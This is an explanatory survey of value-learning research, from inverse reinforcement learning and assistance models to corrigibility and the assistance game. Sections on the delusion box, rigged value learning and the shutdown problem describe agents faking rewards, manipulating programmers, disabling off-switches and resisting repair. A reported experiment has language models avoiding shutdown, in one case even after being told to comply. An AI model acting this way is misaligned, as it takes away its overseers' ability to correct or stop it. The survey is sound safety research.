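*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed using them to discover what a natural system such as an animal is optimising, and for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert. The machine could copy the expert's actions directly, but Ramachandran and Amir argue that the reward function is usually a more compact and transferable description of the task. For example,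 if someone moves the furniture, a robot that knows the reward function can work out a new route.

The algorithms rest on a condition that any candidate reward function must meet. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and the expert follows policy π. Her policy is optimal if and only if, in every state s and for every alternative action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

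where V(s′) is the value of continuing with π from s′. The reward in s itself drops out because she receives it whatever she does next. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture notes, derives the condition directly from the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, V is a linear function of the rewards, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities that a computer can handle easily.

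Suppose a robot sees that its owner always goes from the kitchen to the study and stays there, though at each step she could choose either room. Let K and S be the rewards per step for being in the kitchen and the study, with discount factor γ = 0.9. Under her policy, the study is worth S / (1 − 0.9) = 10S and the kitchen is worth K + 0.9 × 10S = K + 9S. Her choices are optimal if 10S ≥ K + 9S, which simplifies to S ≥ K.

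The robot has learned only that she likes the study at least as much as the kitchen. Rewards of 5 for the study and 1 for the kitchen fit, and so do −2 and −9. Zero for both rooms also fits, because she would then have no reason to prefer one action to another. In any MDP, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, so this reward function is consistent with any behaviour.

Ng and Russell therefore added a second criterion, which favours reward functions that make the expert's actions much better than the next-best alternatives and subtracts a penalty for large rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the algorithm gives the study +1 and the kitchen −1. The robot would infer that its owner dislikes the kitchen as strongly as she likes the study, though nothing she has done shows this. If the penalty is large enough, the algorithm again returns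 zero for both rooms. Later researchers proved more general results about how little behaviour alone can establish about preferences.

### Noisily rational people

Ramachandran and Amir thought it was a mistake to pick a single reward function. In their example, an expert's behaviour fits a high reward in any of three different states, and they argued that only a probability distribution can represent what the observer knows. In the two-room example, if every pair of rewards between −1 and 1 is equally likely beforehand and the owner never errs, the pairs that fit the owner's behaviour average 1/3 for the study and −1/3 for the kitchen. This is a much weaker conclusion than +1 and −1.

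Their method also drops the assumption that the expert is infallible. If Q(s, a, R) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, they assume that she chooses a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(α × Q(s, a, R)) / Z,

where Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Such a person is noisily rational. She usually picks the better option, and she errs more often when less is at stake. The number α measures how reliable she is. At α = 0 she acts at random, and as α grows she approaches perfect rationality. With α = 1, she picks the better of two actions 73 per cent of the time if their values differ by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if they differ by 3.

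The observer starts with a prior over reward functions and multiplies the prior probability of each function by the probability of each action the expert takes under that function. For example, the robot in the study might see the owner walk straight across the papers. Its prior is 0.7 that the papers are rubbish (removal worth 5) and 0.3 that they are a thesis (removal worth −20).

If they are her thesis, walking round them would have been worth 2 more to her than walking across. If they are rubbish, it would have been worth 1 less. With α = 1, she walks across with probability 0.12 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The probability that the papers are a thesis falls to

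0.3 × 0.12 / (0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.73) ≈ 0.07,

and the value of removing them rises from −2.5 to about 3.4. One careless step has changed the robot's decision without anyone asking or answering a question. If the robot had assumed perfect rationality, it would have become certain that the papers were rubbish, and no later evidence could have changed its mind. If it had assumed α = 0, it would have learned nothing.

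The result also depends on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggested different priors for different problems, such as one that puts most rewards near zero or one that favors a few high rewards at goal states. They proved that when the expert is optimal and the observer knows her whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the single most probable answer under one of these priors. The algorithm's penalty for large rewards therefore amounts to an assumption about what people are likely to want.

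To test the method, Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect experts. One had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method and produced better policies. In simulated adventure games, the results improved further with a prior under which similar states tend to have related rewards.

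No people took part, and both experts were trying to maximise a fixed reward they already knew. Ramachandran and Amir state their assumption that the expert isn't exploring and that her policy doesn't change over time, which rules out Cyert and DeGroot's diner. The observer must also choose a value for α. Doubling every reward while halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish someone who cares a lot but is careless from someone who cares less but is careful.

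### An assistant that infers a goal

An assistant has to help while it is still learning what the user wants, whereas an IRL observer watches first and acts later, if at all. Some early assistants had little to learn, such as the COACH system, which prompted people with dementia as they washed their hands. It had a single fixed goal and was uncertain only about how responsive the user was.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues proposed a more general assistant in 2007 and gave the full account in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). Their model, the hidden-goal MDP, is a POMDP in which the assistant can see everything except the user's goal. At the start of each episode, the user picks a goal, such as a dish to cook, from a known list and keeps it until the end. She and the assistant then take turns acting, both trying to reach the goal at the lowest total cost.

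The assistant has a model of the user that gives the probability π(a | s, g) that she takes action a in state s if her goal is g. When she acts, it updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule:

new P(g) ∝ old P(g) × π(a | s, g).

Fern and colleagues start by assuming that the user is noisily rational, with the same exponential formula that Ramachandran and Amir use. In some of their experiments, the assistant also adjusts this model to the user's habits after each episode.

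Suppose a user in a grid of rooms wants wood, food or gold, each equally likely, and steps north. Under the assistant's model, she would do this with probability 0.5 if she wanted wood, 0.9 for food and 0.05 for gold. The probabilities of the three goals become 0.34, 0.62 and 0.03. If the same figures apply to her next step, she will go north again with probability 0.73, so the assistant should help her by opening the north door, even though it does not know whether she wants wood or food.

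Finding the best policy is intractable in general, even when every action has a predictable effect, so the assistant approximates it. For each possible goal, it works out how good each of its actions would be if it knew the user had that goal. It then averages these values, weighting each goal by the probability it currently gives that goal, and picks the action with the highest average. When the goal is very unclear, this often leads it to do nothing.

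The shortcut assumes that the assistant will know the goal one step from now. In the choice between +10 and −6, it therefore values waiting at 5. If the owner gives no sign of what she wants, the assistant will wait forever. It will also refuse to lose even 1 point by asking, since waiting seems to bring the same information without losing any. Fern and colleagues argue that this matters little in many practical cases because users reveal their goals by pursuing them. Their experiments included no questions, but they expected that a little extra look-ahead would be enough to handle questions.

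*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, by Fern and Tadepalli, guaranteed good results for a narrower class of problems. In the model it introduced, the assistant offers help with a particular next action, the user accepts whenever that action suits her goal, and a wrong offer does no harm. If the assistant always offers the action that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their prior probabilities, each refusal eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. With eight equally likely goals, the user will refuse at most three offers.

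Twelve computer science students tested the assistant in two simple games. In the first, they fetched objects from a grid of 49 squares with a door on each side of every square, and the assistant opened doors for them. The two versions of the assistant saved 55 and 51 per cent of the actions a perfect player would have needed without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. In simulations, a deeper search raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent but increased the time per action from about 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

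In the second game the students cooked one of eight dishes, and the assistant could open cupboards, fetch ingredients, mix and heat. It saved 54 to 64 per cent of the actions. Fern and colleagues did not let it pour ingredients into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible. Uncertainty about the dish might have made the assistant careful about pouring, but the experiment did not test this.

A third test used records of 810 occasions on which computer users had opened or saved a file. The assistant suggested three folders at a time and revised its suggestions as the user navigated. Users needed an average of 1.23 clicks with the assistant, compared with 1.37 with an existing prediction program. The users were simulated and accepted every suggestion that shortened their route.

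All three tests gave the assistant a short or complete list of goals. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to learn the list, because nobody can observe a goal directly. If a cook wants a dish that is not among the eight listed, the assistant will mistake the cook's actions for a poor attempt at one of the eight.

The model also assumes that the user is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant", so her policy depends only on the state of the world and her goal. Suppose she is making either pancakes, from flour and milk, or bread, from flour and yeast, and can fetch the ingredients in either order. She moves first. If she starts with the flour, the assistant learns nothing about which dish she is making. Guessing doesn't help on average, because she would have to put a wrong ingredient back, so she fetches both ingredients herself. If she starts with the milk,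 the assistant knows she is making pancakes and brings the flour. An oblivious user who picks the order at random fetches 1.5 ingredients on average, while a user who wants to be understood always starts with the milk or the yeast and fetches only one.

The hidden-goal model treats her actions as fixed probabilities, just as an MDP treats the chance that suction fails, so it cannot represent her choosing an action to inform the assistant. If a real user got into the habit of fetching the distinctive ingredient first, an assistant that updates its model of her could learn to expect it. But it still could not work out in advance that she had a reason to do so, or plan on the assumption that she would.

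Real users respond to the help they get. In the door game, Fern and colleagues noticed that some students kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) say the key difference between Fern and colleagues' model and their own is how each treats the human. In their model, she is a second decision-maker who can gain by teaching.

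## Proposals for agents that learn what to value, 2001 to 2015

Fern and colleagues could give their assistant a short list of goals because someone in a kitchen wants one of a few dishes. Meanwhile, a separate group of writers, most of them outside mainstream AI research, was thinking about machines far more capable than people. Such a machine could bring about outcomes nobody had thought to list, and might also interfere with the process meant to teach it. These writers mostly worked with idealised agents in the style of AIXI and looked for where plausible designs go wrong.

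### Goals as hypotheses

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed that a machine should assign probabilities to its highest goals, as it does to its beliefs. It would then treat what a programmer tells it about those goals as evidence that may be wrong, like a sensor reading. *Creating Friendly AI* contrasts this with a machine whose current goals are "correct by definition", so that any change to them counts as a mistake.

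A programmer might tell a machine to keep a laboratory at 12 degrees when she meant 21. If the machine's goal is by definition 12 degrees, her correction will make it fail, so it has a reason to stop her. If it instead treats the number she typed as evidence of what she wants, her correction is better evidence.

The machine still needs a definition of what the evidence is about. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

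He proposed that a powerful AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. The AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

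Yudkowsky named three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. Spread is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. As these increase, the case for acting should weaken much faster than the case for refraining. When spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

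The essay has no method for extrapolating anyone's wishes. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI takes its knowledge of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces an estimate of his volition. Yudkowsky also warns people not to extrapolate their friends' wishes beyond what the friends would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too inclined to run other people's lives. Even so, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommended the broader family of theories that includes this proposal, which define value by what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

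### Dewey's value learner

In *Learning what to value*, Dewey (2011) turned the idea of uncertain goals into a formula. He first objected that a reinforcement learning agent's goal is still reward, even when designers arrange its surroundings so that it earns reward only by doing what they want. The same objection applies to AIXI and its reward button.

Dewey replaced the reward with a pool of candidate utility functions. Write h for a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, from the start of its life to the end. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

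Σ P₁(h | past, a) × [Σ P₂(U | h) × U(h)],

where the outer sum runs over possible histories and the inner one over utility functions. P₁ is the agent's model of the environment, as in AIXI. P₂ is an evidence rule, which gives the probability that U is the right utility function if h is what happened. The agent therefore scores each possible future using the utilities that would be probable in that future.

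For example, a robot may have to decide whether to throw out its owner's old letters. Under one utility function she wants them gone, and discarding them is worth 4. Under the other she treasures them, and discarding them is worth −10. Keeping them is worth 0 either way. If the two functions are equally likely, discarding the letters at once is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3. The robot can also ask her first. If her answer is 90 per cent reliable under the evidence rule, a yes raises the value of discarding to 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, and after a no the robot keeps the letters. The two answers are equally likely, so asking is worth 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3, and the robot asks.

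The designer had to supply the 90 per cent. Dewey's formula works with any pool of utility functions and any evidence rule, and he leaves open where to get them. A careless evidence rule can undo the design. If it counts any sound of the owner's voice saying "throw them out" as her answer, the robot can play a recording and be sure of 2.6. A better rule could ignore recordings the robot played itself, since the history includes the robot's own actions. But someone has to anticipate that trick and every other one like it.

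### The delusion box

An agent can fake other inputs besides reward signals. At the conference where Dewey presented his paper, Ring and Orseau described a "delusion box" in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The box is a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program for the box and an action in the outside world. Until the agent reprograms it, the box passes observations through unchanged.

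They considered four idealised agents based on AIXI. The reward maximiser programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r the average reward per step it would earn without faking rewards this way. Faking is then worth at least p per step. Not faking is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn full reward whenever there is no box. The agent therefore fakes its rewards once p exceeds 1 / (2 − r), if not before. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

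The goal-seeker wants to observe that it has reached some goal, and the value of doing so halves with each step it takes. If reaching the goal takes ten steps but the box could fake the same result in four, a 1 in 64 chance that the box works is enough for the agent to use it. The third agent wants to predict its observations correctly, so it has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

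The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one of the four that does not use the box all the time, because it learns nothing from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau call it the only one that behaves as designed. However, it is no use as an assistant, since it seeks whatever it cannot yet predict, including things people may not want it to find out.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's own code. A reward maximiser with a working delusion box already gets full reward, so only a change to its program can reduce its total. In a simplified case where the only alternative program always gets zero, they argue that this agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. An owner who tries to repair it threatens its reward. They present most of these results as arguments rather than proofs.

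In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposed defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. A robot whose utility depends on the floor being clean in its model can predict that faking its camera image will leave the floor dirty. This only helps if the model is accurate, but Hibbard replied that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, just as a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

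### Incentives to steer the learning

Even when its observations are accurate, an agent may want to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, pointed out that an agent learning new values already has old ones and will use them to decide how to learn.

An agent thinks it equally likely that cake is good or that death is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 point if it is the good thing and 0 otherwise. If the agent acts now, it causes the deaths, which have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It could instead ask its programmers, whose answer will settle which one is good. If both answers are equally likely, asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

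This depends on the agent judging each future by the values it will have then. Under a slightly different formula, the agent judges all futures by its present even odds. One cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking is worth the average of the two, 1, which is less than 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask. Armstrong thought that Dewey's paper mixed the two formulas by failing to distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent.

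The correct formula has a subtler problem. Suppose the agent can predict that the programmers will answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and get 1 point. If it does not ask, it still gives cake and death even odds of being good, so causing three deaths has an expected value of 1.5 points, and it avoids the question. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and would give up some utility to make sure someone told it that cake was good.

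Good's theorem seems to rule this out, since it implies that an agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. But an ordinary Bayesian who knows that the evidence will point to cake already believes in cake. Armstrong's agent keeps even odds until it asks, so asking changes its objective instead of revealing a fact about it. He proposed to rule this out with a condition he called conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and action a,

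E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct) now.

The agent can still learn, but no action can shift its values in a direction it can predict.

Armstrong found that even this condition was too weak. In a variation, the agent does not yet know which option is easy (three units) and which is hard (one unit), but it will find out before it acts. It expects 1.5 points from choosing the easy option. If a reliable source tells it that the hard option is good, it expects only 1, so it would rather not be told. Yet its probability for cake remains 0.5 on average, as the condition requires. He therefore required the condition to hold given any further fact. He did not know how to build an agent that met this stronger condition, and he suspected that it might be too strong to be useful.

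Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) later analyzed the problem in general terms in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their example, a child will pursue whatever career a parent recommends. Banking will bring a reward of 10 under the reward function for banking, and medicine will bring a reward of 1 under the reward function for medicine. If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can choose a reward function by choosing which parent to ask. They call such a learning process riggable.

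An agent with a riggable process may do things that are bad by every standard it is considering. Suppose the child loses 2 points by visiting the mother, whichever career is right. The child still visits her, because 10 − 2 = 8 is more than the 1 from asking the father. But the visit lowers the score for either career, from 10 to 8 if banking is right and from 1 to −1 if medicine is right.

In an unriggable process, no action changes the expected reward function. This is close to Armstrong's original condition, and it has a similar gap. For example, a coin toss will decide whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent will be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but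 the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

Armstrong and his co-authors call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment and the agent merely finds out what that function is. For instance, if the child's parents always agree, it doesn't matter which one the child asks. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The learning process of the robot with the recording is neither, because the robot can choose a history that makes its preferred utility function probable.

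### The shutdown problem

If the evidence rule is wrong, the programmers need to be able to correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether a capable agent could be built with no incentive to resist correction. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

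As a small test case they took a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine these into a function U with five properties:

- The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
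- It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get them to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious approach is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and to award a fixed payoff c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 + 0.5c on average. If the agent can disable the button at a loss of 1 point, it gets 9 for certain, so it does this whenever c is below 8. If it can instead alarm the programmers into pressing the button, it gets c for certain, so it does that whenever c is above 10.

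Setting c at 10 avoids both problems at first. But if the agent later discovers work worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and disabling it is worth 19, so c has to increase with the value of the work the agent can do.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already suggested a way to do this. He imagined a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary AI would plan to seize the detonator first, but an AI that valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on would have no reason to do so. Armstrong later said he preferred this to making the AI believe that nobody would ever use the detonator, because giving a powerful AI false beliefs could have unpredictable effects.

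Soares and colleagues adapted his method by adding a correction f(a) that depends on the agent's first action a:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]. The first term compensates the agent for the work it will miss, and the second cancels what it expects to gain from shutting down. If normal work is worth 20 and shutting down has a U_S of 1, then f is 19, and the agent expects 20 whether or not anyone presses the button. It will not give up even a tiny amount of U_N to change the probability of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, f is a constant and cannot affect the agent's last choice, so the agent maximises U_S and shuts down.

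Armstrong showed that the same correction works for replacing a goal u with another goal v. The agent pursues u until it receives the signal to change, then pursues v, and it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the button as the most basic form of value learning from observation, in which a press indicates which of two utility functions to use.

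The construction fails on the fourth property. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the software for machinery on a building site. Suppose software that obeys the button gives a U_N of 20 and a U_S of 1. Software that ignores the button saves a little effort, so its U_N is 20.01, but its U_S is −1,000 because the machines keep running after a shutdown. The correction for the second program is 20.01 + 1,000 = 1,020.01, which fully compensates the agent for the damage, so it expects 20.01 even if someone presses the button. The agent therefore chooses the dangerous software for a gain of 0.01.

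The agent may also cause its own shutdown. Before a press, it acts like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button. In another of their examples, a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching it is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then go unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] would be 10. The correction would give the agent the same amount after tails, so it builds the arm. An agent that could not reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that the programmers would press the button.

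Soares and his co-authors thought a different treatment of hypothetical events might stop the agent from building the arm. They were less hopeful about the dangerous software, since the compensation that causes the problem is central to the method. They also rejected penalties for deception and for blocking the button. An agent with such a penalty still searches for harmful actions that the penalty doesn't cover, and they thought building a system that runs this search was a mistake, even if they expected the search to fail.

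The importance of this work depends on how many agents would resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues, following earlier writers, claim that almost any utility function gives an agent a reason to resist, because the agent can achieve more if it keeps running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that agents may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that survival may serve one goal while harming another. He adds that many goals would suffer in a catastrophe, so an agent may have reason to accept shutdown in the cases that people worry about most.

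Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad takes this as evidence that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but as weak evidence about catastrophes, because no serious harm was at stake and the instructions may have been unclear.

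### Assessments from 2014 to 2016

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how to give a machine human values in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 20*, he regarded limits on a machine's capabilities as a temporary measure and thought people would eventually have to choose its motivations. The methods he considered included writing the values out by hand, selecting for them by artificial evolution, and reinforcement learning.

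He illustrated value learning with a sealed envelope. Someone writes down a set of values, seals them inside, and gives a machine the goal of realising whatever values the envelope contains. The machine can't read the paper, but it can gather evidence about what is on it. Its final goal never changes, so it has no reason to resist learning. It also can't gain by steering what it learns, because nothing it does will change what is already written. In later terminology, this learning process is uninfluenceable.

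Human values are not written on a piece of paper, however. Bostrom considered value learning potentially promising, but he thought more research was needed on how to formally define what the machine should learn about. Dewey had left this problem open with his evidence rule.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report that MIRI revised in 2016, Soares considered training a machine on labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. One difficulty is that the examples may fit several goals. If every outcome labelled "good" shows smiling people, the machine might learn to value happy people or anything that looks like a smile. Soares wanted systems that could notice such ambiguities and ask about them. Another difficulty arises when the machine changes its theory of the world. If programmers define diamond by the arrangement of carbon atoms, and the machine later adopts a model of physics in which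 atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what the old labels refer to.

In "Corrigibility" (2015), Soares and his colleagues doubted that uncertainty about utility would make an agent accept correction. They describe a machine meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can simply tell it when they are unhappy. The machine may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it will want to find out. But it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people by turning it off. It is uncertain only about the questions its programmers left open, and their mistake was in how they told it to find the answers. The following year, researchers at Berkeley proposed the off-switch game and argued the opposite, that uncertainty about the objective can itself give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

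## The assistance game, 2016 to 2018

The off-switch game is a special case of a broader model that Hadfield-Menell and the same Berkeley colleagues published in 2016. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), but it is now more commonly known as the assistance game. In it, a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that he saw CIRL as the simplest member of a wider class of assistance games, which could include several people or changing goals.

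### Two objections to plain inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had two objections to the obvious use of IRL, in which a robot infers someone's reward function and then maximises it.

The first is that the robot shouldn't adopt her reward function as its own. If her behaviour in the morning shows that she wants coffee, the robot shouldn't start wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective always to maximise reward for the human, so that what it learns about her changes only how it pursues that objective. After watching her wash her face and then make coffee, it should have the coffee ready the next morning while she is still washing.

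The second objection, which is harder to meet, is that IRL assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if she were alone. But making one quick cup of coffee is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee. The robot might ask what a button does, or try making a cup itself. None of this fits the standard IRL set-up. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal assistant avoids the first problem but not the second, because its user ignores the assistant.

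### The rules of the game

A CIRL game has these parts:

- S, a set of world states, which both players can see.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions available to the human and the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the two actions lead from state s to state s′.
- Θ, a set of reward parameters. Each θ in Θ picks out one reward function the human might have.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward for a step if θ is the right parameter.
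- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior over the starting state and the reward parameter, which both players know.
- γ, the discount factor.

The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. They earn the same reward, which the robot doesn't see, and the world moves to its next state. The parameter θ stays the same throughout and is the human's type, in Harsanyi's sense.

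The reward function does not need a bonus for teaching or learning. The human has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot will earn her more reward, and the robot has a reason to learn because it shares her reward. Economists study a related problem in which an employer must design incentives for an employee who has desires of his own. A robot has no such desires, so any conflict with the human comes entirely from what it doesn't know.

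### Reducing the game to a POMDP

The two players do best by following an optimal policy pair, the two policies that together earn the highest expected reward. Finding one is usually very hard when the players have different information. In a general decentralised POMDP, each player makes private observations, so each has to consider what the other may have seen and what the other believes about her. Algorithms for the general problem take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

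CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step it gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, a table with an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her θ, so her action is evidence about θ.

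Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues illustrate this with a cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The coordinator might tell the robot to prepare meat and give the human the rule "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup". If she prepares tomatoes, the coordinator knows she wants soup.

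The hidden state of this POMDP is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. If the kitchen can hold up to two units of each of the three ingredients, it has 3³ = 27 states, so with two recipes there are 54 hidden states. In a general decentralised problem, the hidden state would also have to include each player's history of observations.

Since both players can see s, the only uncertain part of the belief in this POMDP is the robot's probability distribution over θ. There is therefore always an optimal policy pair in which the robot's action depends only on s and the robot's belief about θ, and the human's action depends on these and on θ itself.

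One conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the proof was either wrong or unclear, because it had the robot simulate a coordinator that also gives the human instructions. Hadfield-Menell spells out the missing step in his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each player can run a copy of the coordinator, since it uses only information they share. The robot carries out its own part of the instructions and ignores the rest.

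The reduction makes each step harder to compute, because the coordinator must choose among |Aᴿ| × |Aᴴ|^|Θ| combinations of a robot action and a decision rule. If the robot and the human have four actions each, there are 4 × 4² = 64 combinations with two recipes and 16,384 with six.

### Paperclips and staples

To show that acting like an expert can be a mistake, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the game into a learning phase and a deployment phase. In their example, each phase has one action. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then works alone and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Under the robot's prior, every value of θ is equally likely.

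After the human acts, the robot gets no more evidence, so the averaging argument applies and the robot should act as if θ were equal to its mean under the robot's belief.

Suppose the human acts as an expert would if working alone. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2, when all three options are worth the same. If she makes two staples, a robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/2. The mean is 1/4, so the robot makes 90 staples, with an expected value of 67.5, rather than a mixture worth 50.

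Now suppose θ is 0.49. The human makes two staples, the robot adds 90 more, and the total is worth 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, for a total of 51. She would have given up 0.02 on her own items and gained about 4.1 overall.

A human who takes the robot's response into account is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. She should therefore make one of each whenever

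51 ≥ 92 × max(θ, 1 − θ),

which means whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot has no reason to change its responses when she does this. After a mixed pair, its mean for θ is still 1/2, and after two staples the mean is about 0.22, so it still makes 90 staples. Each player's policy is now the best response to the other's.

The average gain is small because θ is rarely so close to 1/2. The expert and her robot earn 69 on average, while the teacher and hers earn 69.27. Even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28, so there was little more to gain. The theorem that the example proves is also modest, since it establishes only that in some games the human's best response to a robot running IRL is to violate the assumption on which IRL relies. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors concluded that designers should expect experienced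 users to do this.

One reviewer asked whether the result arises only because the human and the robot have different abilities. In this example it does. If both could make 90 of one kind or 50 of each, the robot could copy whatever the human did, so her best action for herself would also be the best lesson.

### The grid-world experiment

A second test by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows that different abilities are not necessary in general. During the learning phase, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid, starting from the middle. The robot then started from a random square and steered itself, using the same moves. Rewards depended on how close the robot was to certain points on the map. The robot was told where these points were but not how good or bad each one was.

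The robot inferred the rewards with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes a noisily rational demonstrator. The researchers compared two kinds of demonstrator, an expert and a teacher. The expert maximised her reward during the demonstration, which usually meant going straight to the best spot and staying there. In their illustration, the robot learned little from her except where that spot was. The teacher gave up some reward so that the features along her path would be close to those the robot would expect from someone with her preferences. She visited both good areas, and the robot learned about both.

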